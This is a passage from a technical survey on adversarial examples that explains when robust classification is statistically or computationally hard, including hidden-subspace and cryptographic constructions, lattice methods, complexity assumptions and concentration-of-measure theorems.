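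Kumano asked whether a model can be adversarially trained once and then reused on new tasks. The model is a transformer with linear attention, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. It takes as input labelled examples of a new task and the point to classify, and its parameters stay fixed. Kumano trained it on many two-class Gaussian tasks under L2 attacks. With enough layers, training tasks and examples, it approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on a new task, even though the examples in its input are unperturbed. A transformer trained without attacks doesn't reach this error even with unlimited data.

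The new and training tasks all share the same means and variances and differ only by a rotation, so the model can learn a suitable τ in advance and use the examples to work out the rotation. However, Kumano proved that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, and that robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction to get equally close to its own optimum.

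The training budget can also affect whether more data helps. Hayes describes results by Yifei Min and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data with a simple linear loss. For some budgets, more examples steadily reduced the error. For others, the error fell and then rose, or fell, rose and fell again.

Hayes's own results give reason for caution in applying such findings to real data. In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier can learn even when the L-infinity training budget is so large that every training input effectively has the wrong label. In one dimension, with a mean of 1, a noise level of 1 and a training budget of 20, Hayes's classifier was 84.06% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with a maximum possible accuracy of 84.13%.

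The updates cause this. In one dimension, only the sign of the weight affects the answer. When the budget ε exceeds the mean μ, each step on average lowers a positive weight in proportion to ε − μ and raises a negative weight in proportion to ε + μ. The weight therefore needs several steps to become negative but only one to become positive again. With μ = 1 and ε = 1.5, it is positive after about five out of six steps. Networks that Hayes trained on CIFAR-10 with very large budgets did not learn this way.

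Hayes notes that this doesn't contradict the trade-off theorems, which concern perturbation budgets that are small relative to the data. The mismatch arises at budgets large enough to erase the difference between the classes, where nobody would expect a useful robust classifier. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust predictions about how networks behave during adversarial training, but a weaker reason to doubt that weak features cause trade-offs.

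Relying on fewer features has another risk. If the strong coordinate in the worked example came from a photograph's background, the robust rule would fail whenever the backgrounds changed. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied this with one Gaussian feature that always matches the class and another that usually does. They perturbed inputs to fool one classifier, then trained a second classifier on them. When the unreliable feature matched the class moderately often in training, L-infinity perturbations made the second classifier rely on it less. When that feature almost always matched, the perturbations helped only if the reliable feature was easier to separate.

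### A more complex model

In the Gaussian examples with equally common classes, the best robust classifier of any kind is linear, so a more complex model can't improve robust accuracy. In Schmidt and colleagues' second task, by contrast, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an input independently matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ (a different τ from Kumano's).

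Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate matches the true pattern for its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ = 0.1. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled sample as its weights is 99.997% accurate. But even a linear classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights has an average score of 0.2 per coordinate, so an L-infinity budget of 0.4 makes it wrong on nearly every input. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier achieves a low robust error when the budget exceeds 3τ, which is 0.3 here. For smaller budgets, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d samples, where ε is the budget and d is the number of coordinates.

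A simple nonlinear step removes both the need for extra data and the loss of accuracy. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, it undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and recovers the original input. The weights learned from one sample are then 99.997% accurate against any such perturbation. In this task, both problems come from restricting the classifier to a linear rule.

As Hayes recounts, Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that robustness may require a more complex classifier, and proved that for some simple tasks no linear classifier is robust. In Nakkiran's examples, a simple classifier is accurate even under random noise, but only more complex classifiers can be robust. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in these examples arises only among simple classifiers, whereas Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies to classifiers of every kind.

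*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proved a similar result for a sparse-coding model, which is closer to how researchers often model images, text and speech. Each input is a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, plus some noise, and its class depends on a weighted sum of those features.

A simplified version shows why linear rules fail. Suppose there are 10,000 features, one per coordinate. Each is zero with probability 99% and otherwise +0.1 or −0.1, equally often. A typical input then has about 100 active features and a length of about 1, and the sum of its features has a standard deviation of 1. The class is the sign of this sum, so a linear rule that adds up the features is perfectly accurate. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.03 can change every coordinate by 0.0003. This is tiny compared with an active feature, but it shifts the sum by 3, which is enough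 to flip the answer on about 99.7% of inputs.

Other weights don't help. For any w, the score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖/100, and the attacker can shift it by 0.03‖w‖, or three standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one input in nine has a score at least that far from zero, so no linear rule without a bias can exceed 11% robust accuracy.

Suppose the classifier sets every coordinate smaller than 0.05 to zero before adding them up. A budget of 0.03 can't lift an inactive coordinate over this threshold, so the attacker can only use the 100 or so active ones. The largest possible shift falls from 3 to about 0.3, which is still enough to flip about a quarter of inputs. Rounding the remaining coordinates to ±0.1 stops the attack completely.

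In the sparse-coding model, a tiny change to every coordinate counts as noise. It does not change which features are active, so the class stays the same. If the class depended on the sum of the altered coordinates, the attack on the linear rule would change the true class along with the rule's prediction. The linear rule therefore fails partly because of how the model defines the class, although that definition seems reasonable when real features are either clearly present or clearly absent.

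Allen-Zhu and Li proved that low-degree polynomials can't be robust in their model either, and neither can the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by keeping its features fixed at their random starting values. A two-layer network can be robust, because its units can output zero when their input is small. But ordinary training by gradient descent, even with unlimited data and weight decay, produces a network with almost perfect accuracy on unperturbed inputs and almost no robust accuracy.

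Each training step moves a unit's weights in the direction that best matches the labels on average. Most of the weight in each unit ends up on a useful feature, but a small part accumulates along a mixture of all the features, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. An ordinary input contains so few features that it barely activates this part, but an attacker can activate it in many units at once with a small perturbation along the mixture. Adversarial training removes most of the dense mixture and leaves the rest of each unit's weights nearly unchanged. In this task, robustness requires both a more complex model and a different training objective.

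Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Before adversarial training, a ResNet-34 had an ordinary accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Afterward, its ordinary accuracy was above 65% and its robust accuracy was above 42%. Most of its units kept weights close to those from ordinary training, which fits the idea that adversarial training mainly cleans up existing features.

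How much nonlinearity helps depends on the images. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to networks that classify MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust, and with a budget of 0.1 they came close to the best results of the time even without adversarial training. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values and thresholding them would destroy information.

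## Can a task be easy for a linear classifier yet intractable to learn robustly?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse-coding task, adversarial training removes most of the fragility that ordinary training leaves behind. On some other tasks, every standard training method would need an impossible number of steps to find a robust classifier, although one exists and a simple linear rule makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task of this kind. They began with four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile:

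1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

People recognize objects robustly, if not perfectly, which suggests that a robust classifier for photographs exists. Bubeck and colleagues also argue that lack of data is unlikely to explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they prove that lack of computing power could explain it.

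### Modest data is enough with unlimited time

Suppose a learner knows that the two classes come from one of N possible pairs of distributions, and that each pair has a classifier with zero robust error. The learner can list these N classifiers, draw n samples of each class, and test every classifier on the worst perturbation of every sample. A classifier whose robust error on one class exceeds 1% passes this test with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/100). The probability that any such classifier passes is at most N·e^(−n/100). With N = 2^1000 and 70,000 samples per class, this bound is about 0.1%, so the learner can safely pick any classifier that passes.

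The number of samples needed grows only with log N, but there are N classifiers to test, which is infeasible when N is 2^1000. Bubeck and colleagues proved a more general version in which the best classifier has a robust error of δ and the learner accepts an error of δ + δ′. The number of samples is then proportional to log N · (δ + δ′)/δ′².

If the possible distributions form a continuous family, the learner can use a finite list that includes a close approximation of each one. Bubeck and colleagues applied this to classes that a neural network generates from Gaussian noise. The number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the network's number of weights times its number of layers. This is far slower than exponential growth, but a network that generates realistic photographs can have billions of weights, so there could still be too little data in practice.

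### Two distributions that resemble a Gaussian

The hard task starts from two distributions of a single number. The j-th moment of a distribution is the average value of t^j, and the first four moments of a standard Gaussian are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Compare these two distributions with it:

- A equals 1 or −1, each with probability ½. Its first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 1.
- B equals 0 with probability ⅔, and √3 or −√3 with probability ⅙ each. Its first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

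A learner who measures only the first three moments can't tell A, B and the Gaussian apart. But every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B, so a single value is enough to tell A from B.

Bubeck and colleagues use the same idea with more points. A takes m values, which are the zeros of a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family connected with the Gaussian. B takes m + 1 values, the zeros of the next polynomial in the family. With the right probabilities, both distributions match at least the first m moments of the Gaussian. The gap between the values of A and those of B is at least of order 1/√m.

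They then shrink the values slightly and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/m. The moments still match, because adding independent Gaussian noise to a variable with Gaussian moments gives Gaussian moments again. The noise is smaller than the gap by a factor of about √m, so it almost never moves a value of A close to a value of B.

### Hiding them in many dimensions

The next step is to choose k perpendicular directions at random in d-dimensional space and keep them secret. An input's component along each of these directions follows A if the input is in class 0 and B if it is in class 1. In all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian noise. Both m and k are small powers of d.

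Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by computing its k components and checking whether most of them are near values of A or values of B. To defeat this rule, an attacker must move a large share of the components by about 1/√m each, which requires an L2 perturbation of order √(k/m). Bubeck and colleagues can make k large enough relative to m that the rule still works under perturbations of any constant size. That size can even grow almost as fast as √(log d), which is still tiny compared with √d, the length of a typical input.

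A learner who doesn't know the directions has to find them, and matching moments make this harder. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) describes the obvious method for finding a single hidden direction, which is to compute the lowest moment that differs from the Gaussian's. If the first m moments match, this takes roughly d^(m+1) samples in d dimensions and a similar number of steps. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 10^12 if three moments match and about 10^60 if 19 match.

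### One coordinate that reveals the class

So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make it easy, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that equals 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A linear rule that compares this coordinate with ρ/2 classifies every input correctly, and an SVM or logistic regression can learn such a rule in polynomial time.

The rule is also fragile, since moving the extra coordinate by slightly more than ρ/2 flips every answer. If ρ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, a perturbation of length just over 0.05 is enough, while a typical input has length 100. No perfect linear classifier can have a larger average L2 margin, because Fawzi and colleagues' limit on that margin is half the distance between the class means. The means are only ρ apart here, since every other coordinate has a mean of zero in both classes.

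An attacker whose budget is above ρ can change the extra coordinate from ρ to 0 in every input of class 1. The coordinate is then 0 in both classes and carries no information about the class. A robust classifier must still classify these inputs correctly, so it must distinguish the classes using only the other d coordinates.

This means that any efficient robust learner would also solve the task without the extra coordinate. We could take labelled examples of that task, attach 0 to those in class 0 and ρ to those in class 1, and train the robust learner on the result. To classify a new input, we would attach 0 and run the learned classifier. If the input belongs to class 0, this is an ordinary example. If it belongs to class 1, it is an example whose extra coordinate an attacker has moved from ρ to 0, which a robust classifier still classifies correctly.

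Bubeck and colleagues state the result for budgets above ρ, but the same argument works from ρ/2 upward, because an attacker can move the extra coordinate to ρ/2 in both classes. Robust learning therefore becomes hard at almost exactly the budget where the linear rule fails.

### What a statistical query algorithm can do

The remaining step is to prove that the task without the extra coordinate is hard. Nobody can currently prove this kind of hardness for all algorithms, so Bubeck and colleagues prove it for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Estimating one such average from data takes about 1/τ² samples, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01.

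This covers most standard training methods. Gradient descent, for example, uses the data only to compute the average gradient of the loss, whether the model is a logistic regression, an SVM or a neural network.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of d. This holds even if the averages it receives are accurate to within an exponentially small tolerance, an accuracy that no polynomial number of samples could provide.

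The proof uses an exponentially large collection of possible hidden subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each subspace is a single direction, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is c. If the first m moments match those of a Gaussian, the overlap between the two distributions' departures from a Gaussian is at most of order c^(m+1), because all lower-order terms vanish. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical cosine is 0.01, so with 19 matching moments the overlap is at most of order 10^−40. Bubeck and colleagues proved a similar bound for subspaces with k directions.

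Because the overlaps are so small, any one function's average differs noticeably from its average under pure Gaussian noise for at most a tiny fraction of the possible subspaces. Whoever answers the queries can therefore always give the Gaussian average, which is within the tolerance for nearly every subspace. Each query rules out only the few subspaces for which that answer is outside the tolerance, so the learner needs exponentially many queries before it has any chance of telling the two classes apart.

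### Do lattice methods break the bound?

Some problems are hard for SQ algorithms but easy for other algorithms. The classic example is parity, where the label depends on whether a secret set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so a learner can find the secret set by Gaussian elimination. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues wrote that all known problems that are exponentially hard for SQ algorithms but easy for others involved linear equations of this type. Since their task uses real numbers, they thought a polynomial-time solution would be a remarkable breakthrough.

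Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) showed that real-valued problems with a hidden direction can be easy too, at least when the data has almost no noise. Suppose each input's component along the hidden direction is a whole number. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation, and their hidden components must satisfy the same one. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a lattice, can find whole numbers that satisfy this relation. The learner then solves a system of linear equations to get the direction.

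Zadik and colleagues' version needs only d + 1 samples when the hidden component is exactly 1 or −1. The best earlier polynomial-time method needed about d² samples, and lower bounds for two other broad classes of algorithm had suggested that that many were necessary.

The method doesn't work on the task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, because that task has far too much noise. Diakonikolas and Kane's version can tolerate only noise that is exponentially small in d. For d = 1,000, that is roughly 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. The noise in Bubeck and colleagues' task has a standard deviation of 1/m, which is 0.1 if m = 10. Zadik and colleagues say explicitly that they don't get around the known SQ bounds, because the hard examples behind those bounds contain non-negligible noise.

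The added noise is also essential to the proof. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this type of SQ bound doesn't apply to a distribution with only a few exact values, which is the case that lattice methods can solve. Zadik and colleagues note that with a realistic amount of noise, a closely related problem is provably hard if a standard assumption in lattice cryptography holds. This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the task is hard for all efficient algorithms. Researchers still derive SQ bounds from matching moments, for instance in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026).

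### Versions based on cryptography

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction to SQ algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. They also noticed that a robust classifier may exist but take too long to run, even for someone who has its full description. This possibility is missing from the list of four.

Their example uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Class 0 consists of random 1,000-bit strings, and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs from 500-bit seeds. There are at most 2^500 outputs among the 2^1000 possible strings, so at most about one random string in 45 billion is within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier that checks whether a string is within 50 flips of an output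 is therefore almost always right, even after an attacker flips 50 bits. But it has to search through all the seeds, and no efficient classifier can do much better than guessing.

To build a task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, they used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs recognizable. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes. It starts from a square modulo N and repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square modulo N, outputting 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the successive roots are 9, 25 and 16, so the output is 1, 1, 0.

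Anyone who knows the two primes can compute these roots and check whether a string came from the generator. To everyone else, the output looks random, assuming that squares modulo N are hard to recognize without the factors (the quadratic residuosity assumption). Here too, adding a coordinate that reveals the class makes the task easy for a linear classifier but leaves robust learning as hard as before.

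Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the robust classifier in this construction is efficient only against a small, constant number of flipped bits. The key allows a classifier to recognize an unaltered string but not to repair an altered one, and the only known way to handle flipped bits is to try every combination. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is about 170 million combinations for up to three flips and more than 10^23 for up to ten.

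Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with error-correcting codes. In a simplified version, we take a random string r and a secret function F that outputs one bit. In class 0, we append F(r) to r, and in class 1 we append the opposite bit. We encode the result so that a decoder can recover it even after an attacker flips up to an eighth of the bits. Then we put the class label in front as an unencoded bit.

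A linear classifier can get the label from the first bit alone, but an attacker can flip that bit. Someone who knows F can still find the label by ignoring the first bit, decoding the rest and checking the appended bit. But if no efficient algorithm can tell F from a random function, an efficient learner can't use past examples to predict F's value on a new string, so it can't do better than chance under attack.

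This version requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Degwekar and colleagues also built a task on the hardness of decoding noisy linear equations. That task tolerates fewer flips, about the square root of the string's length, but its classes are easier to learn in the ordinary sense, since a learner can even generate new examples of each.

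At the end of 2026, some of these assumptions are more secure than others. The quadratic residuosity assumption fails if someone can factor large numbers quickly, as a large quantum computer could. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Outsiders cannot yet tell which assumptions those findings affect.

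The public evidence on the lattice assumptions is reassuring. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic released one paper with a new quantum attack on lattice encryption and three papers that support the encryption's security. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Degwekar and colleagues' first version is the safest because it would hold even if any particular cryptosystem failed, as long as some one-way function remained.

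### How much do these tasks resemble real ones?

All of these tasks combine an easy, fragile clue with a robust pattern that is hard to learn even without an attacker. If we remove the extra coordinate from the hidden-subspace task, no efficient SQ algorithm can classify even unperturbed inputs. The attacker takes away the easy clue, so the learner has to rely on the robust pattern, which was already hard to find. The tasks therefore prove that robust learning can be intractable when ordinary learning is easy, but they don't show that requiring robustness can make an easily learned pattern hard to learn.

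Photographs seem to differ from the hidden-subspace task, where efficient SQ learners can't get noticeably above chance under attack, however small ρ is. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained in 2018 classified about 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 10% for guessing. Gradient descent can therefore learn at least some robust patterns in photographs. It might be unable to learn others, which could explain part of the remaining gap, but neither construction provides evidence for that. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis.

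Degwekar and colleagues argue that such hardness is unlikely in natural tasks. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn can be used to build a one-way function. If the task also has certain natural properties, it gives a weak form of public-key encryption. Cryptographers have worked hard to find problems with these properties, so it would be surprising if classifying photographs were one of them. Degwekar and colleagues therefore suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably an efficient way to learn it that researchers haven't found yet.

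The guess is reasonable, but the theorem covers only a severe kind of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker reduces every efficient learner to chance accuracy. It does not cover a task on which learners can reach 70% robust accuracy but would need exponential time to reach 95%. That is closer to what researchers see with photographs.

### When a robust linear classifier exists

In the hard tasks, the robust classifier is nonlinear. If some linear classifier is robust on all the data, a learner can find one efficiently. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, proved this for a wide range of perturbations, including all the usual norms. (A half-space is the set of points on one side of a linear classifier's boundary.)

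Their method relies on two facts. First, the weight vectors that correctly classify every allowed perturbation of the training inputs form a convex set, because averaging two such vectors gives another. Second, for any proposed classifier, the learner can compute the worst perturbation of each training input. If the classifier mislabels any of these perturbed inputs, that input gives a linear inequality that every robust classifier satisfies and the proposed one violates.

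Suppose the learner proposes the rule 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 from the first section, and the training set contains (2, 1) with the label +1. With an L-infinity budget of 0.8, the worst perturbation moves this point to (1.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.6. The learner then adds the requirement 1.2w₁ + 0.2w₂ + b > 0 and proposes a new rule. The ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm for convex problems, chooses the proposals so that the search ends after polynomially many. The VC dimension doesn't grow under attack, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for the result to hold on new data.

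Montasser and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for data in which each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. They cite a 2019 result by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues on slightly more complex rules, which use the sign of a quadratic polynomial. These rules are easy to learn without an attacker, but learning them robustly under L-infinity attacks is intractable unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could efficiently solve many problems thought to be hard.

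The answer also depends on the definition of robustness. Montasser and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the original label. They mention a 2019 result by Pascale Gourdeau and colleagues that conjunctions, which are linear classifiers, aren't robustly learnable once the attacker can flip many more than log d bits. Gourdeau and colleagues use the error-region definition, under which the classifier has to match the true rule at the perturbed point. If the true rule lists 40 variables, a random string satisfies it about once in a trillion samples, so the learner sees only negative examples and can't tell which variables are on the list. An attacker can reach a positive example with about 20 flips, so robust learning fails because the learner lacks information, not because the computation is too hard.

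### Noisy labels and the refuted hypothesis

When no linear classifier fits all the data and the errors follow no known pattern, finding a linear classifier close to the best one is intractable in general, even without an attacker. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) therefore relaxes the goal. For inputs with a norm of at most 1, it compares the learned classifier with the best linear classifier at a budget of γ. The learned classifier only has to withstand a slightly smaller budget, and its error may be slightly larger, say by 10%.

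The perceptron makes at most 1/γ² corrections on inputs of length at most 1, and their algorithm builds on a similar limit. Here, however, some examples are misleading and the learner can't identify them, so it picks a misclassified example at random. If the current rule is more than 10% worse than the best, the chance of picking a good example is at least 5%. A run succeeds if it makes enough good picks in a row, so the learner repeats the procedure until a run succeeds.

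For L2 attacks, the running time is about 2^(1/γ²) times a polynomial in the dimension d, ignoring constants in the exponent. For L-infinity attacks, it is about d^(1/γ²). With d = 1,000 and γ = 0.5, these factors are 16 and 10^12. With γ = 0.1, they are about 10^30 and 10^300. A larger budget makes the problem easier because the learner is compared only with classifiers that have a wide margin.

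Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can be much faster for L-infinity attacks. Their proof assumes a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions with at most three variables each. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, and OpenAI published its own refutation.

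The table shows what each hardness result assumes.

| Hard problem | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-subspace task (Bubeck and colleagues) | None, but covers only SQ algorithms | None |
| Trapdoor generator (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues) | Quadratic residuosity | None |
| Secret function with error correction (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | None |
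| Robust quadratic rules | NP ≠ RP | None |
| Robust linear rules, noisy labels, L2 | ETH | The assumption is false |
| Robust linear rules, noisy labels, L-infinity (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | Randomized Gap-ETH | The assumption is false |

Gap-ETH is also refuted, because it is a stronger version of ETH. It assumes that it is hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The cryptographic results are unaffected because they only require that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than polynomial. The SQ bound needs no unproven assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make unconditional bounds like this, for restricted classes of algorithms, more valuable.

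Losing a lower bound doesn't produce a faster learner, because the proofs turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm and no one knows how to do the reverse. The 3-SAT algorithms are also useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design have no advantage on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

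Many of the lost bounds can be recovered, with exponents smaller by an arbitrarily small amount, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to this hypothesis in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c above zero, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether the hypothesis is a reasonable assumption.

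The L2 bound, from *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), should hold almost unchanged, since it already allowed for a small loss in the exponent. The L-infinity bound is less secure. Its factor d^(1/γ²) equals 2^(log d/γ²), with logarithms to base 2, so it differs from the L2 factor only by log d in the exponent, and Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect logarithmic factors there. The claim that L-infinity attacks make this problem harder than L2 attacks do therefore needs a new proof.

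Both bounds also apply only to learners that must output a linear classifier. A learner that may output any kind of rule could conceivably be much faster, and the 2019 paper left that question open.

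## Does concentration of measure make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In the hidden-subspace task, a robust classifier exists but efficient learners can't find it. Several other theorems imply that for some kinds of data, regardless of the training method, either no classifier is robust or only a perfect one is. These theorems use concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional distributions that nearly all points lie close to any given set of substantial probability.

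Bastounis and colleagues give a simple case in their survey of these theorems. Inputs are uniform on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the class is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, so each class is a hemisphere. The squares of the coordinates sum to 1 and all coordinates have the same distribution, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. By Markov's inequality, x₁² is at least 1/√n with probability at most 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions, at most 1% of inputs are therefore 0.1 or more from the boundary. The standard deviation of x₁ is only 0.01, as in the ball that Sutton and colleagues studied, so about 95% of inputs are within 0.02 of the boundary, while two random inputs are about 1.41 apart.

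Even the true rule is therefore fragile under the prediction-change definition, but not under the error-region definition, because any perturbation that changes the rule's prediction also moves the input across the equator and changes its true class.

### Why the shape of the boundary doesn't matter

Dividing the sphere along some other surface, even a very wrinkled one, wouldn't make a classifier more robust. The ε-expansion of a set consists of the set and every point within ε of it. Isoperimetric inequalities identify which sets of a given size have the smallest expansions, and among sets that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere does. In 10,000 dimensions, the points within 0.03 of a hemisphere cover more than 99% of the sphere, so the same is true for any other set that covers half of it.

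For standard Gaussian inputs, half-spaces have the smallest expansions among sets of equal probability. Let Φ(t) again be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. If a set has probability Φ(a), its η-expansion has probability at least Φ(a + η). A set with a probability of 1% has a = −2.33, so a perturbation of length 2.33 can move at least half of all inputs into it, and one of length 4.65 can move at least 99%. These lengths are the same in every dimension, while a typical input has length about √n, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

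### Theorems about nearby errors

If a classifier makes mistakes on a concentrated distribution, almost every input is close to a misclassified one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for inputs on two concentric spheres, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. They measured the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point on the same sphere. Moving along a sphere can't change the true class, so this distance fits the error-region definition. For any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

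With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate below 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit for that error rate. Another network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

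The theorem doesn't make errors unavoidable. A rule that checks whether an input is longer than 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that finds a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

Ordinary training can come very close to a perfect rule without reaching it. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. To classify every point correctly, the ellipsoid must fit between the two spheres, so each of its 500 half-axes must be between 1 and 1.3 long. Training achieved this with unlimited data, but with a million examples it left more than 300 of the half-axes too long or too short. These errors cancelled out on nearly every input, so the estimated error rate was still no more than about 1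 in 100 billion.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated distribution and every way of measuring distance. They also used the error-region definition. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than b away from a set that contains at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

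The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of all inputs were safe, meaning more than b away from every error. By the definition of α(b), at most a share α(b) of inputs would then be more than b away from the safe ones. But errors make up more than a share α(b) of inputs, so some error would be within b of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error, so by the same definition of α, an attacker with an additional budget of b₂ can reach an error from all but a share α(b₂) of inputs.

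The theorem covers inputs with independent coordinates, whatever the distribution of each one, if we measure distance by the number of coordinates changed. With 10,000 such coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an inequality by Michel Talagrand implies that changing at most 304 coordinates in each input is enough to turn at least 99% of inputs into errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks of this kind. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetry on the group of rotations in a similar way.

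### Theorems about every classifier

The error-region theorems don't apply to a perfect classifier. Other theorems do, because they count perturbations that may also change the true class.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a generative model that turns a list of independent Gaussian numbers, z, into an image. (Two of them also worked on the 2015 analysis of linear classifiers.) In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. Any classifier of images also divides up the space of z, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there. If no class has a probability above one half, then a perturbation of length at most η changes the prediction for at least this share of images:

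1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

With η = 2L, that is 83%. Each perturbed image is one that the model could have generated.

With more classes, the nearest boundary is closer. The median distance to it in the space of z is at most 0.67 for 2 equally common classes, 0.36 for 10 and 0.20 for 1,000. For comparison, a typical z with 100 coordinates has a length of 10.

This theorem uses the prediction-change definition and also applies to people, since a person who sorts images is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth model with a very large number of random inputs. This weakens the theorem as an explanation of adversarial examples, because the puzzle is that networks change their answers when people don't.

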